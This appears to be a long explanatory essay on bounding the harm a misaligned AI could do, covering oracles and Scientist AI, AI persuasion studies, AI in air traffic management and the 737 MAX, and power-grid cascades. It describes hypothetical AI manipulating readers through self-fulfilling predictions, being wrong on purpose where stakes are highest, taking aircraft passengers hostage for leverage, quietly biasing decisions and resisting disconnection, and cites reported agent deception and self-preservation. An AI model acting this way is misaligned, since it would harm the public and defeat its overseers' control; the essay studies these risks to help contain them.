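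Yudkowsky's AI starts with no knowledge of our world and has to work everything out from pixels, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous written description of it. Thousands of its training documents explain general relativity, so the model doesn't need to deduce the theory from images of an apple. Many others describe how airports work, what frightens people and how governments make decisions. The model retains much of this knowledge when an engineer runs it in a sandbox without internet access.

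The information a sandboxed model lacks is mostly recent or local, such as today's news, who is asking the question and what they plan to do with the answer. Users supply some of it whenever they write a prompt. A researcher who pastes in a confidential plan and asks for comments tells the model about the plan, the organisation and probably the deadline.

Developers can restrict a model's knowledge by choosing its training text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical writing, filtered to exclude anything after 1913. They tested it on 2,344 historical events to measure its knowledge and check whether that knowledge stopped at the cutoff. Its language understanding was still reasonable. At about four bytes per token, its training text was about 400,000 times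 as large as the first grid in Yudkowsky's story.

Filtering is difficult, though. Another team, which included the computer scientist Nick Levine, built a model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Misdated documents and digitisation errors had let later knowledge in, according to a newspaper article on these historical models, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). A developer who wanted a model to know nothing about its own safety tests, for example, would face the same problem with a much larger and messier collection of text.

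Historical models also offer a fairer version of the apple test. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can rediscover general relativity. With a similar aim, an independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena that puzzled physicists of the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but mostly it imitated the style of old physics books without explaining anything.

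In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that we should expect such failures. On his account, Einstein had too little data to infer general relativity by generalising from examples, and he couldn't deduce its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, which Zahavy thinks language models are structurally unable to do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one historical case. In May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan as calling the result a genuine conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. The historical models are also small, so their failures are weak evidence of what the largest systems can do.

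A sandboxed AI can be dangerous without making any discoveries. To give harmful advice about a power station or a bank, it only has to know what the engineers and bankers who wrote its training text knew.

### Oracles and Scientist AI

An AI that acts on the world only by answering questions is called an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked whether restricting what a superintelligent system can do would be easier than giving it safe goals, which nobody had a general way to do. They found problems with every method they examined for controlling an oracle, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

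The main difficulty is that the AI can choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Suppose developers train an AI to make accurate predictions, and it predicts that a bank will fail. If people believe the prediction and withdraw their money, the bank fails and the prediction was accurate. An AI that has learned to maximise its accuracy would have a reason to prefer predictions that help make themselves come true, even though its developers only wanted it to report what was likely to happen.

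One proposed remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which works like this:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer will become known later, such as next month's wheat price.
2. The oracle writes its prediction. A random device then decides, say one time in 100, to hide the prediction from everyone.
3. If the device hid the prediction, the system later compares it with the real price and gives the oracle a score.
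4. If people read the prediction, the oracle gets no score.

The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer. This works for some forecasts, but not for questions such as "How should we redesign the grid?", where the answer can't be checked unless people act on it. The method also assumes that the AI aims for a high score. The agent that learned to run to the coin's old location shows that training can produce a different goal from the one it rewards.

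In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose building AI that has no goals of its own. They point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued self-preservation, and argue that, as a precaution, we should not rely on agents that plan and act by themselves. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would produce theories to explain the available data and answer questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty in those theories. It would be designed to describe the world accurately, without trying to please people or get them to act on its descriptions.

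If this worked, it would remove a major reason to fear an oracle, since a system without goals has no reason to manipulate its readers. But it would change the AI's propensities without narrowing its scope. People could still act on a wrong answer. They could also ask the system every minute which action would most likely achieve some aim, and carry out each answer. The non-agentic system would then be the planning part of an agent.

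Bengio and his co-authors propose using Scientist AI to speed up research and as a guardrail on other AI systems. The guardrail might estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It might output only "allow" or "block", but if the agent ran a power grid, a wrong "allow" could do as much damage as the agent itself.

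### Counting the bits in an answer

Some proposals for safer oracles limit the size of each answer. An answer chosen from N possibilities carries at most log2(N) bits of information, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of ten carries at most about 3.3. An oracle that gives one yes/no answer a day can send out at most 365 bits in a year.

A page of free text has about 3,000 characters, and Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character. The page therefore holds about 3,000 bits, as much as an oracle giving one yes/no answer a day could send in eight years. Unlike a yes/no answer, it can also contain an argument, a flattering remark or a detailed set of instructions.

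But the number of bits in an answer is a very poor measure of how much harm it can do. Suppose a health authority asks an oracle whether a batch of two million vaccine doses is safe. The batch is contaminated and will seriously injure one person in 1,000. If the oracle answers "yes" and the authority believes it, 2,000 people are injured because of one bit. The same oracle could write a 300-page novel, which contains about 600,000 bits, without hurting anyone.

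The notation for worst cases makes the reason clearer. For an AI that only answers questions, the worst case is:

W = max h(d(a)), over all possible answers a

Here d(a) is what people do after they receive answer a, and h is the harm that results. The length of the answer doesn't appear in the formula. If people would do the same thing whatever the AI said, its answer has no effect on the outcome.

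Short answers have an advantage because people can consider all of them in advance, which nobody can do for every page of text an AI could write. Before asking a yes/no question, the health authority can plan what it would do after each answer and consider whether it could accept the consequences if that answer were wrong. It might decide to release only 1,000 doses at first.

The advantage shrinks when the questions are connected. There are about 10^110 possible sequences of 365 yes/no answers, so nobody can review them all. Each answer might approve a small, tolerable change to a budget, but the year's changes together could close half the hospitals.

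### Do people do what AI tells them?

In practice, the scope of a question-answering AI depends on how readily people believe its answers and act on them. Researchers have tested both in randomised experiments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In its three experiments, 76,977 participants in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A typical conversation moved people by about 9 points compared with a control group, and the most persuasive setup moved them by about 16. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51% and better prompts by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended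 to make their claims less accurate.

A change of opinion on a survey may not affect what anyone does. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested something closer to a decision. In this study of 1,242 people, quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn bonuses for succeeding. The quiz takers went along with the AI about 7.6 percentage points more often than with the humans. When the AI argued for wrong answers, quiz takers' accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than that of people who took the quiz alone.

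This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't out-persuade trained humans. The quiz takers lost money by listening, but the human persuaders had no professional training, and it is much easier to persuade someone to change a quiz answer than to give up their savings.

People also follow AI advice when the AI isn't trying especially hard to persuade them. In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* (Luettgau et al., 2025), a representative British sample of 2,302 people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. That figure is self-reported, and some of them may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

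Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Many evidently relied on the flawed recommendations, even though they were free to ignore them. The sample is small, however, and a doctor with a real patient could order tests or ask a colleague.

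These studies used models that are now well out of date, so they probably understate how persuasive the best current systems could be. They are better evidence that many people will act on an AI's answer without checking it, including when the answer is wrong and they have a reason to care.

### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Ignoring an oracle's answers is the simplest way to make it safe, but this also makes it worthless, because an answer can only do good by changing what somebody does.

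Suppose a company gets 1,000 recommendations a year from an AI, of which 99% are right. Each right one saves $1 million if the company follows it, and each wrong one costs $20 million. Following all of them earns $990 million and loses $200 million, for a net gain of $790 million. If the company follows a random half, it halves both the benefit and the damage. Following none earns nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

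The calculation assumes the ten wrong answers are spread at random. A misaligned AI might be reliable on routine questions and wrong on the ten that matter most to its own goal. If those ten errors cost $1 billion each, the company loses about $9 billion, even though the AI is right 99% of the time. A good record on small questions is therefore weak evidence that people can trust a system with large ones.

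Checking the answers is the best way out of this trade-off, and it works very well for some questions. If an AI produces a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, mathematicians can use the result without trusting the AI. A chemist can test a predicted reaction in a small flask before building a factory around it. Advice on how to run an economy or respond to a military threat is much harder to check, because people often find out whether it was right only after they have followed it. Even checkable answers need someone to check them, and the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had both the training and the opportunity to do so.

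Each decision that follows an AI's advice widens the AI's effective scope, even if its granted scope is still a text window. A sandboxed model that one researcher consults about a single experiment can affect that experiment. If a finance ministry uses the same model for its forecasts, then for its draft budgets, and eventually adopts those drafts with few changes, the model can affect the whole country. An audit of the model's tools and permissions would not detect this wider scope, because neither has changed.

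Human approval limits the AI's scope only to the extent that people sometimes reject what it suggests. If an airline's planners approve every schedule an AI suggests, the AI in effect sets the schedule, with a delay for review.

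## An AI that runs one critical system: commercial aviation

An AI in commercial aviation could set airline schedules, decide how much traffic each airport accepts, keep aircraft apart in the air, or fly them. Setting schedules would be the least dangerous of these.

### Four levels of authority

| Authority | What the system decides | Who can refuse | Time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on schedules | Which routes and departure times to suggest | Dispatchers and traffic managers | Hours to months |
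| Setting traffic flow | How many flights enter an area and which ones wait | Controllers and airlines | Minutes to hours |
| Separating aircraft | Each aircraft's altitude, heading and speed | Pilots | Seconds to minutes |
| Flying aircraft | Engine thrust and control surfaces | Pilots, if there are any aboard | Seconds |

An AI that only suggests changes to tomorrow's departures can do harm only if somebody adopts a bad suggestion. An AI that manages traffic flow could hold back flights across a whole country, but controllers would still keep the remaining aircraft apart. An AI that replaced the controllers could cause a collision, because pilots normally do what controllers tell them. If the AI flies the aircraft itself, it could cause a collision without anybody's cooperation.

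People also have much less time to step in at the higher levels. Controllers normally keep high-altitude traffic at least five nautical miles apart (about 9 km) or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two jets at the same altitude, flying towards each other at 480 knots each, would cover those five miles in:

t = 5 / (480 + 480) hours ≈ 19 seconds

Controllers plan well ahead to avoid emergency corrections, and a person could check most of an AI's instructions at the planning stage. But nobody could properly review an emergency correction in 19 seconds. Human approval is therefore a much weaker limit on an AI that separates aircraft than on one that plans schedules.

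### What AI does in aviation now

Airlines and traffic managers today use AI mostly for advice. Since 2021, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used Flyways, a program from Air Space Intelligence that predicts traffic and weather and suggests routes. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how the dispatchers compare its suggestions and then choose a route themselves. The airline estimates that Flyways saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year.

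In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, hired one company to build two linked national systems under a 12-year, $875 million contract. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the central system of the national Command Center, which balances traffic against the capacity of airports and airspace. Managers there will use it to adjust schedules and reroute flights around storms. The second system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), will be added to FMDS and use its data to predict congestion and recommend changes before aircraft depart.

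SMART advises, then, while FMDS is a tool for the people who set traffic flow. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, traces what happens to a SMART recommendation:

1. FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output, which draws on about 200 streams of data.
2. They forward scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia.
3. The Command Center sends them to individual air traffic facilities.
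4. Managers at each facility decide whether to adopt them.

Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has ruled out replacing them with AI, saying "we do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace", Quartz reported.

Software has taken over a little more of the work in Texas. NASA describes a rerouting system that was tested there over four years of live operations. It finds alternative routes in bad weather and handles the messages between airlines and controllers, who previously negotiated by voice, one flight at a time. People still choose the route, but from options the software finds.

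The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. By 10 November the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These results are promising for delays, but 180 flights are too few to show much about safety. If all of them pass without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about one in 60, whereas the rate of fatal airline accidents is on the order of one in millions of flights. A more useful figure would be the share of recommendations that managers rejected, since their ability to refuse is the main limit on SMART's scope.

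More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the trial. In their letter, published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and had heard that some front-line staff got a few days' notice or none. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, but on day 50 it announced the expansion to all 22 of its high-altitude control centres. The FAA didn't answer the questions about testing and training in its announcement, and House Democrats were still asking for those details two weeks later, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

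Poor training for managers matters even when a system only advises them, because a manager who doesn't know how SMART reaches its recommendations will find it hard to tell which ones to refuse.

Bad advice about traffic flow could also affect safety indirectly. In 2025 a passenger jet and a military helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and investigators found that excessive workload had degraded the controllers' performance. A system that repeatedly sent too much traffic to an understaffed facility could make a collision more likely, even with no authority over any aircraft.

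European regulators also classify aviation AI by how much it leaves to people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2) and more advanced automation (Level 3). Its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it offers a route to approval for an AI that helps a controller but not for one that replaces the controller. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to the aviation products that EASA regulates, although the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation law.

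### How many people could it harm directly?

Suppose that, despite all this, an AI did fly every airliner, and that it was misaligned. The direct harm to people aboard would be limited by how many of them were in the air:

people at risk = aircraft aloft × people per aircraft

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures across the United States on 13 November 2026, according to *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11* (K S, 2026). US airports screen around 2 to 2.5 million passengers on an ordinary day, and just over 21,000 US departures were scheduled for one day in January 2023 (Fortune, *FAA computer outage grounds thousands of flights in and out of US*, 2023), which works out at roughly 95 to 120 passengers per flight. With 120 people on each of the 3,500 aircraft, 420,000 would be at risk. The true number that afternoon was probably lower,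 because some of the aircraft would have been carrying freight or only a few people.

A worldwide estimate can start from passengers instead of aircraft:

people aloft = passengers boarding per hour × average hours in flight

Airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year, or about 570,000 an hour. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, about 1.4 million people are in the air at any moment, roughly one in 6,000 people worldwide.

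More people are at risk if passengers keep boarding after the trouble starts. With a delay of d hours before anyone stops departures, the total is:

people exposed = 1.4 million + 570,000 × d

A one-hour delay brings the total to about 2 million, and a full-day delay brings it to about 15 million. If an AI caused many crashes at once, people would detect it within minutes, so the delay would probably be short. If it caused one crash every few months, investigators might take much longer to find the cause.

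People on the ground are also at risk, so the death toll could exceed the number of people in the air. On 11 September 2001, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with four aircraft, and most of the victims weren't aboard. Even ten times the number of people in the air, a multiple chosen only for illustration, would be 14 million, or less than 0.2% of humanity. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but on the *Playbook*'s scale it would still count as bounded loss of control, because people could contain it by not flying.

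### Clearing the sky in 2001 and 2026

An operator can't make aviation safe by switching everything off, because the aircraft already in the air have to land before they run out of fuel. For the next few hours, somebody has to fly them and guide them down.

The fastest clearance of US airspace took place on 11 September 2001. At about 9:45 a.m., FAA managers ordered every civilian aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport. Around 4,500 were in the air, and the sky was clear of them by about 12:15 p.m., although nobody had ever rehearsed this. Canada also took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States. If a single AI had run the airspace of both countries, Canada might not have been able to help.

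The grounding of November 2026 was less drastic. The FAA stopped nearly all departures but let most flights already in the air continue. Controllers had recorded 827 diversions by 7:05 that evening, including 670 returns to the departure airport. The aircraft in the air landed safely, and medical evacuations and deliveries of life-saving medicines continued. Departures resumed after more than four hours. *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the stop hadn't directly caused all of them.

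The disruption began when a router started flooding the network with data while a contractor in Arkansas was replacing an old copper connection with fibre. Radio and radar became unreliable at as many as 17 of the 22 high-altitude centres. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said officials had found no evidence of malicious activity, and CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) carried a White House statement that there was no sign of a "nefarious act". Officials haven't blamed SMART, whose expansion the FAA had announced three days before the disruption.

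Both groundings are good evidence that people can close a country's airspace within hours without a crash. They are much weaker evidence that people could do the same if an AI ran the airspace. In 2001 the controllers had working radar and radios, and in 2026 the pilots had several backups. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) lists radio contact between aircraft, onboard equipment that detects nearby traffic, satellite phones, and light signals from control towers. Most of these backups rely on a trained person who is ready to take over. A misaligned AI might also resist when engineers try to disconnect it, unlike a faulty router.

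### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much harm a very simple program can do if it has authority over the right part of an aircraft. Boeing gave the airliner a piece of software called MCAS to make it handle like older 737s. MCAS could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. It worked roughly like this:

1. A sensor on the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air.
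2. If the angle looked dangerously steep, MCAS tilted the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds.
3. If the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped and waited five seconds.
4. If the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA didn't let it carry passengers again until November 2020.

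MCAS followed its designers' rules using a false measurement, and this was enough to kill everyone aboard both aircraft because of what the software controlled. It had no plan and was never trained, so it couldn't have learned a wrong goal.

MCAS's control over the aircraft also grew during development. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS would move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. It could also repeat the movement as long as the sensor reading stayed high, so the limit on each movement did not limit the total. Anyone who assessed only a single movement would have badly underestimated the software's effective scope.

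Boeing's fix mainly reduced the program's control over the plane. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it back up. Someone who knew nothing about how the program made decisions could still see why these changes made it safer.

Intelligence still matters. A more capable program might have detected that the two sensors disagreed, or that the aircraft was about to hit the sea. But a capable program with a bad goal might have been harder to stop than MCAS, which did nothing to prevent the pilots from disabling it.

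The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault did disable the program. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them work out what was wrong, and they cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. Cutting the power would also have worked against a much cleverer program, as long as that program could move the stabiliser only through the motor. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, but that wasn't enough, because by then they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel that was supposed to replace the motor.

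### What could a misaligned controller gain?

Crashes would kill people without giving an AI power over the survivors, so they wouldn't amount to takeover. Control of aviation could amount to takeover only if it gave the AI lasting power.

An AI that flew every aircraft could gain leverage by threatening the people aboard, and a government might concede a great deal to save 420,000 lives. But the threat would last a day at most, because every aircraft has to land or run out of fuel, and nobody would board another one. Once the passengers were safe, the government could withdraw its concessions, unless it had conceded something hard to take back, such as control of another critical system. In that case aviation might be a step towards takeover, but the lasting power would come from the other system.

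The AI could instead refuse to let aircraft fly until people met its demands. This threat could last much longer, but it would also take much longer to become intolerable. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, passenger air traffic worldwide was 94% lower than a year before. Airlines suffered badly, but governments kept functioning and people still had food. Ten years earlier, ash from an Icelandic volcano had closed most of Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights and lost an estimated $1.7 billion. That loss is above the *Playbook*'s threshold for bounded loss of control, but the closure came nowhere near threatening human control of Europe.

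Freight gives an AI somewhat more leverage than passengers do. Aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight but about a third by value, including medicines, electronics and urgent spare parts. Passenger flights normally carry much of this in their holds. In 2020 airlines kept cargo aircraft flying and loaded freight into passenger cabins, so the pandemic doesn't show how well the world would cope without air freight. Stopping all air freight would probably cause shortages of some medicines and halt some factories within days or weeks, and the damage could spread to other sectors. Ships, trains and trucks could replace much of the lost capacity, though more slowly. Few countries depend on aircraft for most of their food.

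A misaligned AI might do better by not threatening anyone. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* reports that airlines have privately worried about how the FAA will decide which flights to move when schedules conflict. A system that slightly favoured one carrier in thousands of these decisions could shift a lot of money over several years, and other carriers would find the bias hard to prove. This would give the AI real power over the industry, but the FAA could end it by replacing the system. An AI that ran flights well for years might also persuade people to trust it with jobs outside aviation, which would widen its scope.

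None of these routes leads to takeover through aviation alone, because the AI would not control its own supply of electricity and replacement chips, or anything that people couldn't live without for a few weeks. This conclusion assumes that the AI's effective scope, and not just its job description, is limited to aviation.

### What limits the harm, and how automation weakens the limits

Pilots are the most important limit on an AI that keeps aircraft apart, because they can refuse an instruction. Most airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and works independently of controllers. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, this system directed a Russian crew to climb while a controller was telling them to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet, and 71 people died. Pilots are now clearly required to follow the onboard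 system if it conflicts with a controller, so a similar instruction from an AI controller should be much less likely to cause a collision.

Checks like these can be very powerful in combination, provided that they fail independently. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous instruction to all 3,500 aircraft over the United States. Pilots miss it 1% of the time, and the onboard system then fails to prevent an accident in 10% of those cases. The expected number of aircraft lost is:

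3,500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3.5

Without the onboard system it would be 35. If the AI also replaced the pilots and ran the onboard system, it could be all 3,500, because the same fault or bad goal would defeat every check at once. (The percentages are invented, and in practice pilots would stop trusting the controller after the first accident.)

Pilots could become a weaker check on the AI well before full automation removed them. A person who only takes over in emergencies gets very little practice. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, let it stall, and all 228 people aboard died. An airliner with one pilot would also lose the second opinion. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that the evidence didn't yet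 show that airliners with one pilot at the controls during cruise could be as safe as those with two.

Something similar could happen to controllers. In May 2026 the FAA cut its target for the number of controllers in 2028 by more than 2,000, to 12,563, and cited better technology among its reasons. Margaret Wallace, a former military controller who now teaches in Florida, told PhocusWire that the agency should have waited until it had proved the technology. The cut leaves fewer people to take over if an AI doing controllers' work fails, even though it gives AI no new permissions. If a future system kept aircraft apart by itself for ten years, there might be no experienced controllers left to clear the sky as their predecessors did in 2001.

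Having separate manufacturers also limits the damage. Boeing, Airbus and other companies build aircraft with different control software, so a fault in one model doesn't normally affect the rest. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines could keep flying their other aircraft. An AI that ran air traffic control wouldn't automatically gain control of any aircraft, because controllers send instructions to pilots and don't move the control surfaces.

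This separation would disappear if every manufacturer used the same AI to fly its aircraft. Planning software is already becoming more concentrated. Air Space Intelligence supplies flight-planning software to Alaska, Delta and United, and now supplies traffic-management software to the FAA. If both products share a flaw, an airline may miss the FAA's mistake because its own system makes the same one. A failure in a shared component can also spread widely. R. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, said that the failure in the November grounding "propagated around the country" because it was in the communication system and not at one site.

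The last limit on the harm is that people can stop flying, so even a very bad failure in aviation should end. Doing without flights is easier than doing without electricity or food, but it would become harder if hospitals relied on automated aircraft for daily deliveries, or if countries closed railways because flying had become so cheap. Full automation could also make it harder to stop flights quickly. Thousands of human crews can each decide not to take off, but without human pilots the decision would rest with a few regulators and executives, who would face heavy losses if they grounded every aircraft over a false alarm.

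Regulators can be slow to use this option even when the system responsible doesn't conceal its faults. After the Lion Air crash, investigators soon had data showing that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down. Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about the fault, but airlines kept flying the 737 MAX until the second crash, 132 days after the first.

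## Single systems on which others depend: electricity, computing and AI research

People can stop flying if aircraft become dangerous, but they can't easily stop using electricity, because water pumps, phone masts, petrol stations and hospitals all need it. If a country shut down its grid to stop a misaligned AI, it would also shut down much of what people needed to get through the outage. Two AIs that each run "one critical system" can therefore have very different effective scopes, depending on what else relies on each system.

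### Tight coupling and cascading failure

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why small faults grow into disasters in some systems but not others. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. He called a system tightly coupled if it has little slack, so each step follows quickly from the last and nobody can pause the process or find a substitute for a missing part.

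A university is complex but loosely coupled, because most problems there can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them.

Both properties make cascading failure more likely. In a cascade, one component fails and overloads or disables others, which then do the same to their neighbours. Stix and colleagues cite Perrow when they explain why some deployment contexts are high-stakes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), at the think tank RAND, warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that a critical failure of an advanced AI could disrupt many essential services and worsen existing weaknesses in other sectors.

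Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and instant obedience. He doubted that any human organisation could provide both. An AI might, since it could watch every substation and act on all of them within a second. This is a serious argument for letting AI run a grid, but doing so would give one system authority that is now divided among hundreds of people and companies.

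How much harm a failure does depends on how long the other systems can hold out. A simple model is:

H(T) = h₀ × T + sum of hᵢ × max(0, T − bᵢ)

Here T is the length of the outage and h₀ is the direct harm per hour. Each dependent system i has a reserve, such as batteries or stored fuel, that lasts bᵢ hours, after which its failure adds hᵢ per hour. Suppose that a blackout does $10 million of direct harm per hour. Phones have four hours of reserve and then add $20 million per hour, and water has 24 hours and then adds $50 million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

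| Length of blackout | Direct harm | Phones | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $30 million | 0 | 0 | $30 million |
| 12 hours | $120 million | $160 million | 0 | $280 million |
| 72 hours | $720 million | $1,360 million | $2,400 million | $4,480 million |

The longest blackout lasts 24 times as long as the shortest but does about 150 times the harm. The model leaves out some of the worst effects, such as repair crews being unable to coordinate because the phones are dead. An AI that could delay grid repairs would therefore be much more dangerous than one that could only interrupt the supply.

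In aviation, most of the reserves last for days or weeks, so the total rises slowly.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that affected roughly 55 million people. Spanish investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack, and nobody has blamed an AI.

A panel of experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators traced the collapse to a cascade of excessive voltage, a cause it had not seen in a European blackout before. Protective equipment disconnects generators when the voltage gets too high. Many of the Spanish generators had been helping hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it up further and caused more generators to disconnect. The whole grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

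Nobody could have intervened usefully in that time. In the previous half hour, operators had noticed unusual oscillations and taken standard steps that calmed them but also raised the voltage. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and this accident suggests he underestimated their complexity.

The Spanish government's inquiry into the blackout found that the grid operator had scheduled too few power stations that could control voltage, and that some generators had done less to control it than the rules required. The operator disputed its share of the blame. A single AI in charge of the grid and all the generators might have noticed the shortage and prevented the blackout, or it might have made the same mistake everywhere.

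Recovery took most of a day. Engineers started hydroelectric plants that can run without outside power, drew electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected the country piece by piece. Portugal restored its transmission network shortly after midnight, and Spain did so at about four in the morning. Spanish authorities linked several deaths to the outage, including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes.

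Spain could call on its neighbours because separate operators ran their grids, just as Canada could take in American flights in 2001.

### How hard would a catastrophic blackout be to cause?

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) analyses a much larger blackout. It estimates that to do $100 billion of damage, people using AI would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would cause roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

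If a hundred million people lost power for seven days, the outage would total 700 million person-days. The best-known attack on a grid, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 56,000 customer-days. The hypothetical outage is about 12,000 times as large, or somewhat less if each customer is a household of several people.

The Iberian blackout caused roughly 28 million person-days without power, assuming the average person lost power for half a day. That made it about 500 times as disruptive as the Ukrainian attack, although nobody intended it. GovAI's figures work out to a cost of about $143 per person-day, which would put the Iberian blackout at $4 billion, within the range of analysts' early estimates.

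GovAI found no single technical problem that prevents an attack from doing $100 billion of damage. The main obstacle is coordination, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for expensive precautions. An AI that helped unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside wartime. Attacks that do $10 billion of damage look considerably easier, and GovAI suggests that they may be more useful warning thresholds.

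### Would an AI that already runs the grid face the same obstacle?

GovAI's analysis concerns people who attack a grid from outside, so applying it to an AI that runs the grid requires inference. Coordinating an attack would probably be much easier for the AI. An outsider needs access to many facilities and an understanding of how they fit together, while the AI starts with both because its job is to coordinate those facilities.

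The AI's reach would still depend on how much of the grid it ran. The United States has three largely separate grids, and dozens of organisations balance supply and demand within them. The largest, PJM, covers about 67 million people, so an AI would have to run PJM and at least one other large operator to affect 100 million directly. A cascading failure could spread further, but nobody could be sure in advance how far. Deployers could preserve this limit by not letting one AI run neighbouring regions.

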